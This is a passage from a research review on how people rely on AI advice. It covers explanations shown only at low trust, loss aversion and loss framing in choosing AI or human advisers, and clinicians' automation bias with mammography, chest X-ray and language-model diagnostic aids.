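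This may be why the charts in Hunsicker and colleagues' experiment didn't expose errors. Participants had to read the CV to check a chart, and anyone who had read it carefully could rate the applicant without the chart. A student answering an LSAT question, by contrast, can check one argument instead of working through every answer.

In *Engaging with AI*, Chen, Luo and Sra (2025) describe users as weighing the mental effort of evaluating advice against its benefits, and accepting the advice uncritically if the effort seems too high. In their experiment on meal planning for people with diabetes, participants gave up 94 of 203 correct first answers after the AI suggested a wrong one. Confidence scores, which take little effort to read, improved accuracy. The evidence on other formats is unclear because Chen, Luo and Sra attribute better decisions to text explanations in the abstract but to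 visual ones in the results section.

Incentives also affect whether people make the effort to catch errors. Mishra and colleagues paid a fixed fee, so their participants earned nothing extra by catching one. Cohen and colleagues paid 10 shekels for each correct answer, but explanations didn't help with the visual puzzles even though the pay was the same, so money alone doesn't make people catch errors.

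Loss aversion could matter here because it raises the value of catching a mistake. Suppose the adviser judges the prices of second-hand bicycles and each wrong verdict costs the buyer €30. The buyer can spend two minutes checking each explanation and reassess the bicycle when a check raises doubts. Per 100 bicycles, this takes about 13 hours and results in seven fewer mistakes than following every verdict without reading the explanations, a saving of €210. That is worth about €16 an hour to a buyer with a λ of 1 and about €35 an hour to a buyer with a λ of 2.25. If both value their time at €25 an hour, only the second buyer checks.

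An explanation that users can check might therefore help people more if they are more loss-averse, while one that is merely persuasive may not. This is a prediction, because none of these experiments measured λ.

### Giving reasons only when trust is low

A user who has seen an adviser fail may read its explanations more critically than one who trusts it completely. Srinivasan and Thomason (2026), in *Adjust for Trust*, tested whether explanations work better when only people with low trust receive them. Designers hope to do something similar after an error, although in this study low trust triggered the explanation, rather than the error itself.

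Participants each solved 30 problems. They answered alone, saw the AI's answer and confidence score, and gave a final answer. They then learned the right answer and rated their trust in the AI's ability to help them, from 0 to 10. In one task, people with university degrees answered school science questions with two options, and were right 67% of the time alone. In the other, doctors chose among four diagnoses for synthetic patients, and were right 74% of the time alone. The AI was simulated. In some versions, its confidence scores were accurate and it was right 71% of the time. In another, its confidence scores were too high and it was right 64% of the time.

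Users' trust in the AI predicted whether they followed its advice. In cases where doctors' first diagnosis differed from the AI's, they accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses when their trust was high, compared with 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low, compared with 40% otherwise.

Srinivasan and Thomason then compared people who never saw explanations, people who always saw them, and people who saw them only when their trust was 4 or lower. The explanations were three or four sentences supporting the AI's answer. Explaining only at low trust reduced under-reliance at those moments by 13% to 31%, depending on the task and version of the AI, and improved accuracy by 10% to 19%.

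The sum of the over-reliance and under-reliance rates fell by 9–38%, so people seem to have become better at telling right advice from wrong. If the explanations had only persuaded people to follow advice more often, over-reliance would have risen as under-reliance fell, and the sum would have stayed roughly the same.

Always showing explanations worked less well. It reduced doctors' accuracy, and in one version of the science task it increased under-reliance when trust was low. Srinivasan and Thomason suspect that people who were always shown explanations saw many misleading ones and stopped believing them. A designer who wants explanations to win back a sceptical user may therefore have to withhold them when that user doesn't need them.

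When users had high trust (9 or 10), the researchers instead gave them one or two reasons why the AI might be wrong. These counter-explanations reduced over-reliance when trust was high by 10% to 23%. Combining both kinds of explanation produced the best overall accuracy. The combination also worked with a real language model, in an experiment with 30 people in each group. Under-reliance at low trust was 44.4% with the explanations and 65.1% without them, and over-reliance at high trust was 42.4% with them and 56.4% without.

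The explanations may not account for all of the improvement, because people who saw a supporting explanation also had to wait 15 seconds before giving their final answer. In a separate experiment, a 10-second pause after the advice, with no explanation, reduced over-reliance among people with high trust. A message that the AI was "thinking", shown before the advice, did not help people with low trust. But nobody tested a pause after the advice on them, so it is unclear how much of their improvement came from having time to think.

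The comparison at low trust is also less reliable because explanations can change trust, so each group's low-trust moments may involve different people and problems. A few persistent sceptics could account for many of the low-trust moments. The groups were also small, with 30 people in each for the science task and 20 doctors in each for diagnosis.

Using this method outside the laboratory would require knowing each user's trust. Srinivasan and Thomason tried five ways of inferring it from earlier interactions, for example from how often the AI had recently been right. The best estimates correlated at only 0.51 with the trust that new users reported. None of the methods scored above 0.50 on a measure of how well they detected low trust, where 1 is perfect. Designers would probably have to keep asking users how much they trust the system.

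Even an accurate trust rating could miss people who stop following an adviser because of loss aversion. Of the two car buyers who lowered their estimates equally after the adviser's first error, only the one with a λ of 2.25 stopped following it. If both rated their trust at 7 out of 10, a system that gave explanations only for ratings of 4 or below would give neither buyer an explanation. The experiments could hardly have revealed this problem, because participants who answered wrongly only missed a ten-cent bonus and lost no money they already had.

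## Does loss aversion predict reliance, with or without an explanation?

Loss framing can change whether people choose human or AI help, but the direction of the effect differs between experiments. In the closest study of losses and explanations together, people resisted advice that looked like a loss, and asking for an explanation made little difference. No published experiment appears to have measured people's loss aversion (λ), shown them an AI adviser's error and then given an explanation to a random half of them. So we don't yet know whether λ predicts who returns to the adviser.

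### Three kinds of loss

Researchers who study AI advice use the word "loss" for three different things.

| Kind of loss | Example from the used-car market | Has the adviser made a mistake? |
|---|---|---|
| Loss framing | A buyer starts with €50 and forfeits €5 for each wrong decision out of ten, instead of earning €5 for each right one | Not necessarily |
| A recommended loss | The adviser tells an owner to sell for €1,000 less than they paid | Not necessarily, and the advice may be excellent |
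| Harm from an error | A buyer follows the adviser and overpays by €1,000 | Yes |

Only harm from an adviser's error is directly relevant to whether people return to that adviser. An owner who can't bear to sell at a loss may still be quite forgiving of a bad valuation, and the reverse is just as possible.

Sunstein and Gaffe explain in *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion* that people who dislike being advised to take a loss penalise the algorithm "for pessimistic projections rather than inaccuracy", so this reaction is separate from a reaction to error. In their example, a bond trader uses an algorithm that projects next month's returns for various trades. The trader tends to follow it when it projects a profit. When even the best trade has a negative projected return, the trader may prefer their own judgment or that of a more optimistic colleague, hoping to find a profit that isn't there.

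A trader with this bias might return to the algorithm straight after a disastrous error if it next projected a profit. The bias could even keep the trader relying on a bad algorithm, because one that always projects profits gives no reason to look elsewhere until the money is gone. We can therefore infer little about how people react to mistakes from evidence that they resist recommended losses.

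### Does loss framing make people choose the AI?

Bockstedt and Buckman (2025), in *Humans' Use of AI Assistance*, tested whether loss framing could reduce algorithm aversion. In several studies, participants could delegate a task to a human or an AI assistant. When they earned money for good performance, they strongly preferred the human, even when they had evidence that the AI did better. When they started with an endowment and lost money for poor performance, they delegated to the human and the AI at similar rates. This held across different levels of task complexity and incentive sizes.

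Loss framing removed people's preference for the human here, but it didn't lead them to prefer the better assistant. People who cared only about their earnings should have favoured the AI wherever it had outperformed the human.

In *Casting out the devil with Beelzebub?*, Bizer, Filiz and colleagues (2024) also expected loss framing to make people choose the algorithm more often, but they found the opposite. They had 200 German students do 50 rounds of a tedious coding task so that the pay would feel like their own money. Half of the students earned €5, paid as a banknote, and then faced an investment decision that could cost them €3. The other half earned €2 and could win another €3. Each student chose whether an algorithm or a human expert would make the investment decision, knowing the odds for both.

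The values in the table use a λ of 2.25 and leave out diminishing sensitivity and decision weights. Including them would not change which adviser has the higher value.

| | Value of the algorithm | Value of the human expert | Algorithm's lead | Students who chose the expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance to win €3 | 2.10 (wins 70% of the time) | 1.80 (wins 60% of the time) | 0.30 | 9 of 100 |
| Risk of losing €3 | −2.03 (loses 30% of the time) | −2.70 (loses 40% of the time) | 0.68 | 23 of 100 |

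The difference between 23 and 9 is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.007), but its size is uncertain (95% confidence interval roughly 4 to 24 percentage points).

Loss aversion alone can't explain why any students chose the expert. Both advisers led to the same two payouts, €2 or €5, but the algorithm gave a better chance of the €5, so it was the better choice for anyone who judged both by the same reference point, whatever their λ. The students who chose the expert must have had some other reason, such as preferring human advice or doubting the stated odds.

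Loss aversion affects how strong that other reason has to be. Suppose a student's liking for human advice is worth 0.50 on the table's scale. The student chooses the expert when there is money to win, because 0.50 is more than the algorithm's lead of 0.30. That lead grows to 0.68 when there is money to lose, so the student chooses the algorithm instead. Loss framing should therefore reduce the number of students who choose the expert, which is the direction Bockstedt and Buckman found. For Bizer and colleagues to get their result, the strength of whatever attracted students to the expert must have more than doubled when they could lose money.

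Bizer and colleagues suggest that a possible loss makes the decision feel more serious, and that people avoid algorithms more when the consequences are serious. But some students may simply have hurried and picked the larger number. Students who could lose money compared a 30% chance of losing with a 40% chance, while students who could win compared a 70% chance of winning with a 60% chance. Picking the larger number meant choosing the expert when they could lose and the algorithm when they could win. About 14 such students in every hundred would be enough to produce the whole difference.

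A third study, *Gain-loss separability in human- but not computer-based changes of mind* (Lin and colleagues, 2023), examined recommendations about risky decisions. According to Bizer and colleagues, the difference between gains and losses affected trust in a human's recommendation but apparently not in a computer's.

If Lin and colleagues are right, loss framing could change how often people choose an AI by making the human alternative more or less attractive, without changing their view of the AI. Similarly, *Till Tech Do Us Part* found that betrayal aversion put people off human advisers but not algorithmic ones.

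Under gain framing, Bockstedt and Buckman's participants strongly preferred the human, whereas 91% of Bizer and colleagues' students chose the algorithm. In both studies, loss framing brought the shares of people choosing the human and the AI closer together, which could happen if the prospect of losing money made people less sure of the choice they would otherwise have made.

That account is hard to reconcile with the evidence in *Humans' Use of AI Assistance* that loss framing works by increasing situational awareness, or people's grasp of what is happening around them. More alert participants in Bizer and colleagues' experiment should have been more likely to notice that the algorithm had better odds, not less.

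How people learned about the advisers may matter more. Someone who has evidence of an AI's past performance can overlook or forget it, so extra alertness could well help. Bizer and colleagues' students were shown the odds, so alertness could add little and a wish for human judgment could affect their choices more. This seems the most plausible way to reconcile the results, but it is a guess until somebody tests both kinds of framing with both kinds of information.

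In another experiment, loss framing seems to have made people rely too much on an AI. Gurney, Miller and Pynadath (2023), in *The Role of Heuristics and Biases During Complex Choices*, asked 397 people to find the best setting of two dials. Participants had to try a combination to learn how good it was, and they chose when to stop searching. They did two tasks alone and then two with an AI helper that controlled one dial. The score counted either points gained or points lost, which participants tried to keep low.

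When the AI helped, people in the loss frame tried about 20 fewer combinations over two tasks, and people in the gain frame tried 6 fewer. Scores also fell significantly in the loss frame but stayed about the same in the gain frame. Gurney and colleagues suggest that people in the loss frame trusted the AI too much.

Part of the drop may simply be because people in the loss frame had searched more when they worked alone, so they had more effort to cut and perhaps more tiredness to recover from. Trying fewer combinations is also an imperfect measure of accepting advice, because the AI moved its own dial whether or not the participant agreed.

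None of these experiments tested people who had just seen an adviser fail. The students in Bizer and colleagues' experiment chose once, based on stated odds, before anything had gone wrong. They also chose between an algorithm and another person, whereas a car buyer who stops relying on an adviser usually uses their own judgment instead.

### When the advice itself looks like a loss

*Explanation Seeking and Anomalous Recommendation Adherence*, by Jenkin, Kelley, Ovchinnikov and Ying, comes closest to studying loss and explanation together. In the experiment, which Smith School of Business describes in *Explaining Away AI Insights*, 363 business students played hosts on a rental site like Airbnb. They learned that similar homes had rented for between $110 and $170, and each chose an initial price. A human or an AI adviser then recommended a higher or lower price, and the students could ask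 for an explanation before setting a final price. Every recommendation would have increased their expected revenue.

Students whose adviser recommended a lower price were significantly less likely to accept the advice than students whose adviser recommended a higher one. The reluctance was weaker when the adviser was an AI. The researchers suggest that people consider AI more competent at tasks that depend on data.

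Only about half of the students asked for an explanation, and they were less likely to ask the AI than the human adviser. Many who asked still kept their original price. Jenkin and colleagues conclude that seeking an explanation had a limited effect on whether people followed the advice, even after accounting for the type of adviser.

Whether a host sees a price cut as a loss depends on how they calculate its effect on earnings. Suppose a host charges $150 and rents the home on 60% of nights, earning an average of $90 a night. At $130, the home would rent on 80% of nights and earn $104. The cut would bring in $26 a night from extra bookings and lose $12 on bookings the host would have had anyway. A host who treats these as a separate gain and loss, and has a λ of 2.25, weighs the $12 loss as $27 and refuses the cut. With a λ of 1, the host accepts it. A host who compares total earnings with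 the previous $90 sees only a $14 gain and accepts whatever their λ.

An explanation that focuses on the 80% chance of a booking may not help because it leaves the host thinking about the price. Smith School of Business reports that people often struggle to use the probabilities in AI explanations. Presenting the change as $104 a night instead of $90 might work better because it gives the host another reference point, but the rental study doesn't settle that.

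The experiment compares two kinds of advice but does not compare people with high and low λ. Students may have rejected lower prices because they thought the advisers undervalued the property, or because they saw little point in a cut when the home already had a good chance of renting. Either belief would produce the same pattern even in people with no loss aversion.

People also do not always resist a lower number. In a master's dissertation on financial decisions, Roberts found that participants gave more weight to advice to reduce their planned investment than to advice to increase it. Investing less puts less money at risk, so the lower figure may have felt like protection from a loss. Participants preferred a human adviser only when the advice was to invest less.

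People may follow an AI more often when doing so would avoid a predicted loss. Jakubik, Schöffer and colleagues took this hypothesis directly from prospect theory in *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022). In their pilot study, 121 people saw an AI's recommendations while deciding whether to approve loans. One group also saw how much money the AI predicted they would make or lose with each option. Another saw which features most influenced the AI, and a third saw no explanation.

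When the AI predicted that lending would lose money, people followed its advice 80.6% of the time if they saw the predicted loss, compared with 70.7% with no explanation and 68.4% with the features. Seeing a predicted profit made little difference. The result for losses fits the hypothesis but could be due to chance (p = 0.08). The predicted losses were also imaginary, since participants' own bonus was four cents for each correct decision.

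The extra reliance did not improve decisions. People who saw predicted outcomes rejected 29% of the AI's wrong recommendations, compared with 38% of those who saw no explanation, and accuracy was between 65% and 67% in every group. An explanation that mentions a possible loss may therefore persuade people even when the prediction is wrong, because they still want to avoid the loss.

The rental study cannot show whether explanations restore reliance after an error. Nobody saw the adviser make an error, so there was no lost reliance to restore. The students also chose whether to see the explanation, which makes its effect hard to judge.

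For example, suppose that without an explanation, half of the users have doubts and would follow the advice 30% of the time, while the other half would follow it 60% of the time. If only the doubters ask for an explanation and it raises their rate to 45%, a researcher who compared the two halves would still find that people who had read an explanation followed the advice less often than people who hadn't. If only the confident half asked, an explanation that had no effect would appear to increase reliance.

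People may also avoid explanations for reasons unrelated to the advice. The Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard describes an experiment in which participants decided which of two unemployed borrowers would receive a real $10,000 loan. Roughly 80% chose to see the AI's risk scores, but only about 45% chose to see how the AI had reached them. The institute attributes this to people avoiding information that would have made them confront a conflict between money and fairness. A loss-averse user might avoid an explanation because it brings back a painful mistake, or seek it out to prevent another. A study would therefore have to assign explanations at random to separate their effect from the effect of choosing to see them.

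### An error, a possible loss and an explanation

In *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Haduong and Smith (2024) combined more of the elements needed to answer this question. They asked 302 people to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine, a task on which people do little better than chance. Everyone first judged two practice reviews with feedback, and the AI was wrong about one of them. The researchers then gave one group the AI's verdicts alone, a second group the verdicts with the most influential words highlighted, and a third group the verdicts with a short argument written by ChatGPT.

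Each participant judged eight reviews under each of three payment rules. The basic rule paid 50 cents for a right answer. The loss rule also deducted 80 cents for a wrong one, and the time rule paid 50 cents only for right answers within 30 seconds. The AI was right about half of the reviews. Participants answered alone, saw the advice and then gave a final answer. The researchers could therefore measure how often participants corrected a mistake after right advice and how often they kept a right answer after wrong advice.

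The effect of possible losses depended on the explanation. With ChatGPT's arguments, people under the loss rule were 5% worse at accepting right advice and 8% worse at resisting wrong advice. With highlighted words, they accepted right advice more often and resisted wrong advice about as well as without the rule. With no explanation, the main change was that they were 6% worse at resisting wrong advice. The statistical models showed no clear direction for accepting right advice, so these differences are only suggestive.

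Participants took the threat of losses seriously. They spent 40% longer on their first answer and 10% longer considering the advice, but their accuracy hardly changed. The extra time may have been of little use to those who saw ChatGPT's arguments. ChatGPT could have argued for either verdict on the same review, so reading its argument carefully would have done little to show whether the verdict was right.

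The loss rule also combined loss framing with higher stakes. A right answer left people $1.30 better off than a wrong one, compared with 50 cents under the basic rule. People may have behaved differently because more money depended on each answer, which even a person with a λ of 1 would notice.

Haduong and Smith measured risk aversion, a general dislike of uncertainty, rather than loss aversion. They used a personality questionnaire and a list of choices between safer and riskier gambles. Based on the questionnaire, 65% of participants were risk-loving, but based on the gambles, 70% were risk-averse. People who scored higher in risk aversion on either measure were less likely to accept correct advice, but neither score predicted whether they would resist wrong advice.

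These associations concern people's reliance in general, not how much an explanation changed it. Everyone saw an error before the main task, but the researchers did not measure reliance before that error, so they couldn't tell whether anyone was recovering. In their pilot, Jakubik and colleagues also showed every participant one AI error during practice and randomly assigned the explanations, but they measured neither reliance before the error nor λ.

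### What a direct test would need

The missing experiment would begin by measuring λ, before participants meet the adviser. A researcher could offer a series of 50-50 bets in which the possible loss stays at €10 and the prize rises. Someone who first accepts when the prize reaches €18 has a λ of about 1.8. The losses should be real, perhaps taken from money participants earned in a task like Bizer and colleagues' coding exercise. Some bets should offer only gains, because someone who dislikes all uncertainty will also refuse many of the bets with a possible loss and might otherwise look loss-averse.

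One session of bets may not be enough to measure loss aversion reliably, since the correlation between sessions in Tversky and Kahneman's study was only 0.55. If the errors in different sessions are independent, the reliability of an average over k sessions is kr/(1 + (k − 1)r), where r is the reliability of one session. With r = 0.55, two sessions give a reliability of 0.71 and four give 0.83. Using several gambles in each session should also help.

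The prediction also depends on what the bets measure. Mrkva, Johnson and colleagues (2019) describe rival theories in which loss aversion comes from attention and memory, emotion, a preference for the status quo or feelings of ownership. If a high λ partly reflects a preference for the status quo, it might predict that people stick with whatever they already do, including following the adviser. Mrkva and colleagues also discuss an account in which loss aversion increases with age and decreases with experience. Age and experience could also affect reliance on AI directly, so the researcher should record them.

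Loss aversion may predict reliance only weakly. Srinivasan and Thomason report that earlier studies found no link between people's general propensity to trust, a personality trait, and their reliance on AI. Loss aversion could be just as unrelated to what people do with a particular piece of advice.

After the bets, everyone would use the same adviser for a while, then make the same costly mistake by following its advice. A random half would get an explanation of the failure, and the rest would get a neutral message that takes just as long to read, so that extra time to think couldn't explain any difference between the groups. The researcher would then record whether people follow new advice, some of it right and some wrong. People should also be able to skip a decision, as a car buyer can, because if they have to choose between the adviser and themselves, and judge both by the same standard,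 loss aversion favours whichever is more accurate.

Measuring trust instead of behaviour could give the wrong answer. In *Interacting with fallible AI*, the combined performance of people and AI returned to its earlier level after a period of AI errors, as did people's self-reported reliance on the system. Their reported trust did not recover in the same way, so a questionnaire about trust would have suggested that the errors had done lasting damage to cooperation.

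Szeli (2020) measured trust in financial advice by the losses people were willing to tolerate, which would cause a different problem here. People with a high λ probably tolerate only smaller losses from any source, so λ would predict this kind of "trust" even if loss aversion were unrelated to trust in the adviser.

The simplest analysis would fit this equation to the decisions made after the message:

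reliance = a + bE + cλ + d(E × λ)

E is 1 for people who got the explanation and 0 for the others. The coefficient c shows whether more loss-averse people rely less on the adviser when they get no explanation. The coefficient d measures how the effect of the explanation changes as λ rises, which is the question about recovery. If d is 0.05, the explanation raises reliance by five percentage points more for someone with a λ of 3 than for someone with a λ of 2. Finding out whether λ also predicts the size of the fall in reliance would require a second group that never sees an error.

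But prospect theory doesn't predict a straight line. A buyer who can pass on a car follows the adviser when:

λ < (G/L) × p/(1 − p)

G is the gain from a fairly priced car, L is the loss from an overpriced one, and p is the buyer's estimate of the adviser's accuracy. In the earlier example, G was €700 and L was €1,000. After an error, p fell from 0.80 to 0.73, which lowered the limit on λ from 2.8 to about 1.9. If an explanation restores the estimate to 0.80, it changes the decision only for buyers whose λ is between those limits.

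With people both below and above those limits, d could be close to zero even though λ determined exactly who came back. The researcher could deal with this by varying the stakes. If a fairly priced car were worth €1,200 to the buyer, the limits would be 3.2 and 4.8. The explanation should then bring back people with a λ of 4 and make no difference to those with a λ of 2.25, who would have kept following the adviser anyway. Few rival theories would predict that the stakes would affect who responds to an explanation in this way.

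The test also has to account for people's beliefs about the adviser's accuracy. More loss-averse people may lower their estimate of it further after an error, or learn less from the explanation. λ would then predict recovery because it was associated with differences in learning, not because losses weighed more heavily in the decision. Researchers could check this by asking people to estimate the adviser's accuracy before the error, after the error and again after the message, with a small reward for accurate estimates.

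A good control would be to tell a random half of each group that the adviser was right in, say, 800 of its last 1,000 cases. Beliefs about accuracy should then hardly differ within that half. If the explanation still helped some people more than others, depending on their λ, it would have to work in some way other than by changing those beliefs, such as by making the next mistake seem less bad. Comparing people whose final estimates match would not be enough, because the explanation may have changed who gives each estimate. Someone who estimates the adviser's accuracy at 80% after reading an explanation may be an ordinary user whom it persuaded, while someone who gives that estimate without one is more likely to be an optimist.

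Testing whether loss aversion changes the effect of an explanation takes many participants. Suppose people follow about half of the advice, each person makes one decision, and the researcher wants an 80% chance of detecting an effect. About 800 people are enough to detect that an explanation raises reliance by 10 percentage points. If it raises reliance by 15 points in the less loss-averse half of the sample and 5 points in the other half, detecting that 10-point difference takes about 3,100 people. Each half's effect is estimated from half as many people, which doubles its variance, and subtracting one effect from the other doubles the variance again.

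Errors in measuring λ increase the number of participants needed, because they put some people in the wrong half. The number rises to about 5,700 if the measure's reliability is 0.55, and to about 4,400 if it is 0.71. Asking each person for ten decisions would reduce the 4,400 to about 1,600 if one person's decisions correlate at 0.3. The researcher would have to withhold the right answers until the end, or people would learn from the adviser's new successes and errors. Haduong and Smith had 302 participants and Jenkin and colleagues had 363, so even if they had measured λ and found no interaction, they could easily have missed one that mattered.

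## How do clinicians respond to wrong AI advice and to its explanations?

Clinicians often follow an AI adviser's wrong diagnoses, even in their own specialty, and they also reject many of its right ones. Explanations reduced these mistakes in some studies and made no difference in others. Most of the research compares how clinicians handle right and wrong advice across many cases. None of the studies here tracked clinicians' decisions after they had learned of an AI error and then seen an explanation. One experiment came close by telling clinicians after every case whether the AI had been right, but it didn't test explanations.

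### Does experience protect against wrong advice?

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms after seeing suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

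| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The most experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions best, but they still got more than half of those mammograms wrong. Part of each drop in the table comes from losing the help of a right suggestion, so the drops overstate how much wrong suggestions hurt accuracy compared with reading alone.

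In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues compared reading with wrong AI suggestions to unaided reading. They tracked the eye movements of 10 readers from the UK's breast screening programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that readers caught 39% of cancers when the AI missed them, compared with 71% when they read alone. The readers also spent less time looking at images in which the AI had missed a cancer.

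False alarms from the AI did not have this effect. Diagnostic Imaging (2026) reports that when the AI flagged a cancer that wasn't there, readers correctly cleared 39% of the cases with the AI and only 21% without it. This may be because a flag gives readers a particular spot to examine and dismiss, which they don't have when the AI misses a cancer. Readers were not most reluctant to accept the AI's all-clear, as they should have been if the fear of missing a cancer governed their reliance. But readers who look at an image only briefly may never notice a reason for that fear.

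Other studies disagree about how much experience matters. *Evaluating Cognitive Biases in AI-Assisted Mammography Interpretation* (Pesapane, Latronico and colleagues) found that the least experienced radiologists were the most likely to follow wrong advice, but it had only six readers. *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists* (Yu, Moehring and colleagues, 2024) covered 140 radiologists and 15 chest X-ray tasks. It found that years of experience, subspecialty and familiarity with AI tools did not reliably predict how AI assistance affected a radiologist. The mammography study is newer but too small to overturn that finding.

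*Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) also found no clear effect of experience on how often radiologists in one hospital system agreed with the AI's positive findings. The most experienced quarter of radiologists agreed with 80.6% of these findings, and those with 6 to 10 years' experience agreed with 87.2%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Even if agreement rates are similar, experienced radiologists could be better at choosing which findings to reject.

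Experience probably helps most when it lets a clinician reach the right answer alone. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, lists of possible diagnoses from a language model helped less experienced physicians but not specialists. Less experienced clinicians therefore tend to gain more from good advice and lose more from bad advice. *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* likewise reports that AI support was especially promising for inexperienced clinicians. But its participants were right 62.5% of the time when the system suggested the correct diagnosis and 40.0% of the time when it suggested a wrong one.

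Training in AI use does not remove the problem either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial in Pakistan of 44 physicians with 20 hours of AI training, which covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Each physician diagnosed six fictional patients and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six patients.

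Physicians who got only error-free recommendations named the right diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for those whose recommendations contained errors in three cases. If the errors affected accuracy only on those three cases, it fell there by about 29 percentage points. Physicians could choose whether to consult ChatGPT, and NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% did. The trial measured diagnostic accuracy, so it can't show whether physicians who caught an error then consulted ChatGPT less.

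### Do image-based explanations expose errors?

In medical imaging, an explanation is often a heat map that marks the parts of an image that most influenced the AI. If the map highlights something irrelevant, a clinician has a reason to doubt the diagnosis. In a trial published in 2023, Jabbour and colleagues tested whether clinicians would notice such highlighting. According to The Hospitalist, the researchers randomly assigned 226 hospital clinicians to see AI predictions with explanations and 231 to see them without. The clinicians judged whether patients with acute respiratory failure had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Some of the predictions came from a deliberately biased model.

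PSNet, a patient safety site run by a US government agency, gives the clinicians' accuracy without AI as 73%. Healthcare Dive reports how the AI changed it:

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Standard AI | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased AI | −11.3 points | About −9 points |

The explanations therefore recovered only about a fifth of the accuracy that clinicians lost when using the biased AI, and even that improvement could have been due to chance. Yet the heat maps contained clues to the bias. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the biased model's heat maps explicitly highlighted irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80.

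A heat map that highlights a patient's bones suggests that the AI's reasoning is poor, but it doesn't show what is wrong with the patient's lungs. A clinician who notices the problem still has to make the diagnosis alone, and one who was already unsure may keep the AI's answer because they have no better one.

Later work suggests that marking the image can also make people accept advice too quickly. In *Care to Explain?*, Prinster, Mahmood and colleagues (2024) compared two kinds of explanation for chest X-ray diagnoses. Local explanations marked the relevant part of the patient's X-ray, and global ones showed similar images from earlier cases. The 220 physicians, from radiology, internal medicine and emergency medicine, each read eight X-rays with advice from a simulated AI, according to AuntMinnie's *Radiologists prefer local AI advice over global*.

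Applied Radiology's *Study Says Incorrect AI Advice Influences Diagnostic Decisions* reports that radiologists and other physicians tended to trust the AI's diagnosis sooner when it came with local explanations, whether or not the diagnosis was right. Prinster and colleagues also found that the type of explanation affected physicians' performance and trust even when they were unaware of it. Asking clinicians which explanations they find helpful may therefore not reveal which ones mislead them.

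Pesapane and colleagues got a more encouraging result with mammograms. Their six radiologists over-relied on deliberately misleading AI advice in 36.1% of cases without an explanation and about 17% with a heat map. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports that the less experienced readers benefited more. Breast radiologists may find a heat map easier to use because it marks a small area they know how to examine, while Jabbour and colleagues' clinicians had to choose between three diseases that can look alike. The size of the benefit is very uncertain because the study had only six readers, all from one centre.

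A sensible-looking explanation can also make a wrong diagnosis harder to reject. *Fool Me Once?* (2024) compared written and visual explanations of medical images and found that performance depended on whether the explanation and the advice matched in correctness. Correct explanations misled users into agreeing with the AI when it was wrong, and explanations with a lot of incorrect information lowered performance when it was right.

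These conflicting results are typical. *Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine*, a review of research on clinicians, includes 13 studies that tested how explanations affected performance. Explanations improved it in five, made no difference in six and worsened it in two.

### Reasoning and citations from language models

A clinician might find a language model's written reasons easier to check than a heat map. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 cases without AI or with one of three kinds of output from GPT-4. GPT-4 made enough errors that the researchers did not plant any.

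| What radiologists saw | Cases the AI got right | Followed right diagnoses | Followed wrong diagnoses | Accuracy compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A diagnosis with little or no explanation | 15 of 20 | 81–90% | 25–31% | +5.0 points |
| Five possible diagnoses, ranked and briefly justified | 13 of 20 | 75–88% | 63–80% | +2.5 points |
| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 16 of 20 | 91–94% | 30% | +12.2 points |

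The table counts only the first diagnosis in the ranked list. The ranges show how the rates varied depending on whether the explanation itself was right. Only step-by-step reasoning improved accuracy by more than chance could easily explain.

Radiologists who saw GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning followed wrong diagnoses about as often as those who saw hardly any explanation, although Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists recognise the AI's mistakes. Those who saw the reasoning did better partly because GPT-4 got one more case right when it reasoned step by step. The reasoning does look much better than the ranked list for recognising mistakes, perhaps because a list of five diagnoses seems complete and discourages people from considering others.

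When the researchers adjusted for the AI's errors in a statistical model, the reasoning still had an advantage. But it had no significant advantage when they compared only cases in which the three kinds of output were all correct or all incorrect. The evidence on wrong advice is limited because each group saw only four to seven wrong diagnoses, and some radiologists would have made the same mistakes without help.

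Even on cases within their own subspecialty, radiologists who saw the reasoning were 13.0 percentage points more accurate than those without AI. In the study of rare blood diseases, by contrast, specialists gained nothing. Biased output from the language model in that study greatly reduced the benefit for other physicians, and further step-by-step reasoning did not restore it.

Citations let a physician compare the AI's answer with a textbook or guideline, so they might seem safer than reasoning. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested citations in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, with 46 physicians working in dermatology who each answered 16 questions. The physicians first answered alone, then saw the AI's answer with passages from its sources. They judged whether each passage supported the AI's answer and could change their own answer.

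The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, although some of the gain may have come from thinking about the question again. Their judgments of the citations strongly predicted whether they changed their minds. The table covers the 219 decisions in which either the physician's first answer or the AI's was right, but not both.

| | The AI was right: physician switched to its answer | The AI was wrong: physician gave up a right answer |
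|---|---|---|
| At least one citation seemed to support the AI | 93 of 121 (77%) | 15 of 23 (65%) |
| No citation seemed to support it | 17 of 50 (34%) | 2 of 25 (8%) |

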